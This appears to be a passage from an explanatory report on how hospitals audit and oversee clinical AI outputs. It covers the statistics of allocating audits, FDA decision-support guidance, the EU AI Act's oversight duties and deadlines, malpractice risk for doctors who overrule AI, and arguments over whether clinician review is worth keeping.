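A hospital with several kinds of AI output can estimate its overall error rate more precisely by auditing most where the error rate is least certain. Suppose about 10% of replies to patients with complex conditions contain an error, compared with about 1% of replies about repeat prescriptions. If both kinds are equally important and equally quick to audit, the hospital should audit about three replies about complex conditions for every one about repeat prescriptions. Dividing 400 audits this way estimates the average error rate as precisely as splitting 500 evenly.

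This follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) extends it to cases where nobody knows in advance where the AI is unreliable. Each new human answer corrects the estimate for one task and shows how uncertain that task still is. The method then chooses the task where another answer seems likely to help most for its cost, giving extra weight to tasks with little data so far.

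In simulations, this method matched the precision of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. In a real survey of 68 questions, where an AI predicted people's responses, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Ye and colleagues did not test the method in a clinic, and a hospital could reasonably start with an even split.

Auditing where uncertainty is greatest also leaves few audits for simple replies, the ones a hospital would most like to stop reviewing. To skip review for those, the hospital still needs 299 audits of simple replies alone, with no errors found. Audits of other replies don't count because an excellent record on one type of request, such as repeat prescriptions, is not evidence of how the AI handles another, such as chest pain.

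The count also has to restart when the AI changes, because clean audits of one version are not evidence about the next. A new model, new instructions or access to different parts of the chart can introduce new errors. At 20 audits a week, reaching 299 takes 15 weeks. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the hospital will never finish. It would have to audit faster, persuade the supplier to keep the old version running, or keep reviewing the AI's suggestions.

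A change in the mix of patients can also make the old count obsolete, even if the software hasn't changed, as the changing mix of liver cancers did in the West China data. A hospital should restart its count if, for example, it opens a children's ward or starts using the AI in another language.

Some changes are harder to notice, so audits have to continue after review stops. Clinicians may not report a problem themselves, as the heart-sound experiment showed. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. At the old rate, about 18% of weekly samples would still include an error, so after finding a single error, the hospital should do more audits before it brings back full review.

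### What American regulators expect

Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In non-binding guidance from January 2026, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. The FDA adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a medical device, but one that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease can be exempt.

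In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had placed the limit on time-critical use under the third criterion, which covers software that supports a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes the overall approach as unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

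The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules just because software gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary records can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours can't. In the transcript of the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official adds that other predictions about the next 24 hours may still qualify, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

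The FDA also recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, point out missing data, and put the most important information first. This could shorten review, but there is no required detection rate or minimum review time. The official suggested no specific tests when asked what evidence would show that clinicians can review a recommendation independently.

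The FDA's rule depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the clinician is. A doctor with 36 seconds for a recommendation about a chronic illness may have no more time to check it than one responding to an alarm, but only the alarm is urgent enough to fail the rule's time test. The exemption also does little for a hospital that wants to accept medical decisions automatically, because it covers only software that leaves the judgement to a clinician.

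### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the AI too much. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

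Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not explicitly require a clinician to check every output. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to confirm each match separately, but it has no such rule for medicine. This seems to allow a hospital to review only a sample of low-risk outputs, though other laws and the device's approval may be stricter.

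*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This is a serious gap because hospitals usually decide how many drafts a doctor has to review in an hour. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since faulty advice still misled the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

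The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to most diagnostic and imaging AI from August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI medical devices are high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, as is the case for the vast majority. The industry had asked to be covered only by the existing medical device rules, but lawmakers refused. The duties may change again before 2028, because the European Commission can still remove requirements that duplicate those rules and has separately proposed applying the AI Act only partly to medical devices.

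### Who is to blame when the doctor disagrees?

A reviewer is useful only if they are willing to overrule the AI, but doing so may expose them to a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock juries considered two invented malpractice cases. 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

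In both cases the AI was right and the patient suffered serious harm, so the study does not show that jurors punish doctors who correctly overrule the AI. But a doctor has to decide before knowing whether the AI is right. Accepting a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary scan, while rejecting a correct alarm leaves a record that a lawyer can use. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more tests to protect themselves. If they do, review will remove fewer of the AI's false alarms.

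Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This gives hospitals another reason to audit their AI, since an audit would produce those figures. They also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, though Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time.

These were simulated trials, and there are few real precedents. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that US malpractice law generally holds the doctor responsible for negligence even when AI was involved. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible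 for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular AI product. If such laws pass, a hospital could no longer rely on the reviewer's signature to protect it from liability.

### Is clinician review worth keeping?

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review is a flawed safeguard that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a doctor examining a thyroid nodule by ultrasound thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

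Experiments on detection largely suggest that human review is unreliable, since clinicians often missed more than half of the errors. But an unreliable check can still be worth the time. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of draft replies and reviewers correct a third of the errors. At 36 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 drafts takes ten hours and corrects six or seven errors, or about one every hour and a half. That is a good use of time if the error is a missed blood clot, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. This calculation assumes that reviewers introduce no errors of their own.

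Clinicians may also know things that an audit can't detect, such as that a patient has already stopped taking a drug or looks much sicker than the chart suggests, and they can act before any harm occurs. The AMA insists that doctors must stay involved in decisions and cannot be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The AMA has an interest in that conclusion because it represents doctors, but this doesn't weaken the argument about what clinicians know.

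It is weaker when the AI has all the information relevant to a task. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI alone can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than doctors who use the same AI, although such tests cover only part of clinical practice.

Duke Health's commentary *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets four conditions for useful review. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene. A hospital that gives a doctor 36 seconds per message and then blames the doctor for a missed error has not provided enough time to assess the output.

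The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that hospitals, for now, give reviewers a limited, clearly defined job, with training and support. In the longer term, he proposes that regulators test whether AI systems are safe without constant supervision, especially for places with few medical resources. In a clinic with no radiologist, patients may otherwise get no expert reading at all, so an unreviewed AI reading could help them even if the AI makes more mistakes than a radiologist would.
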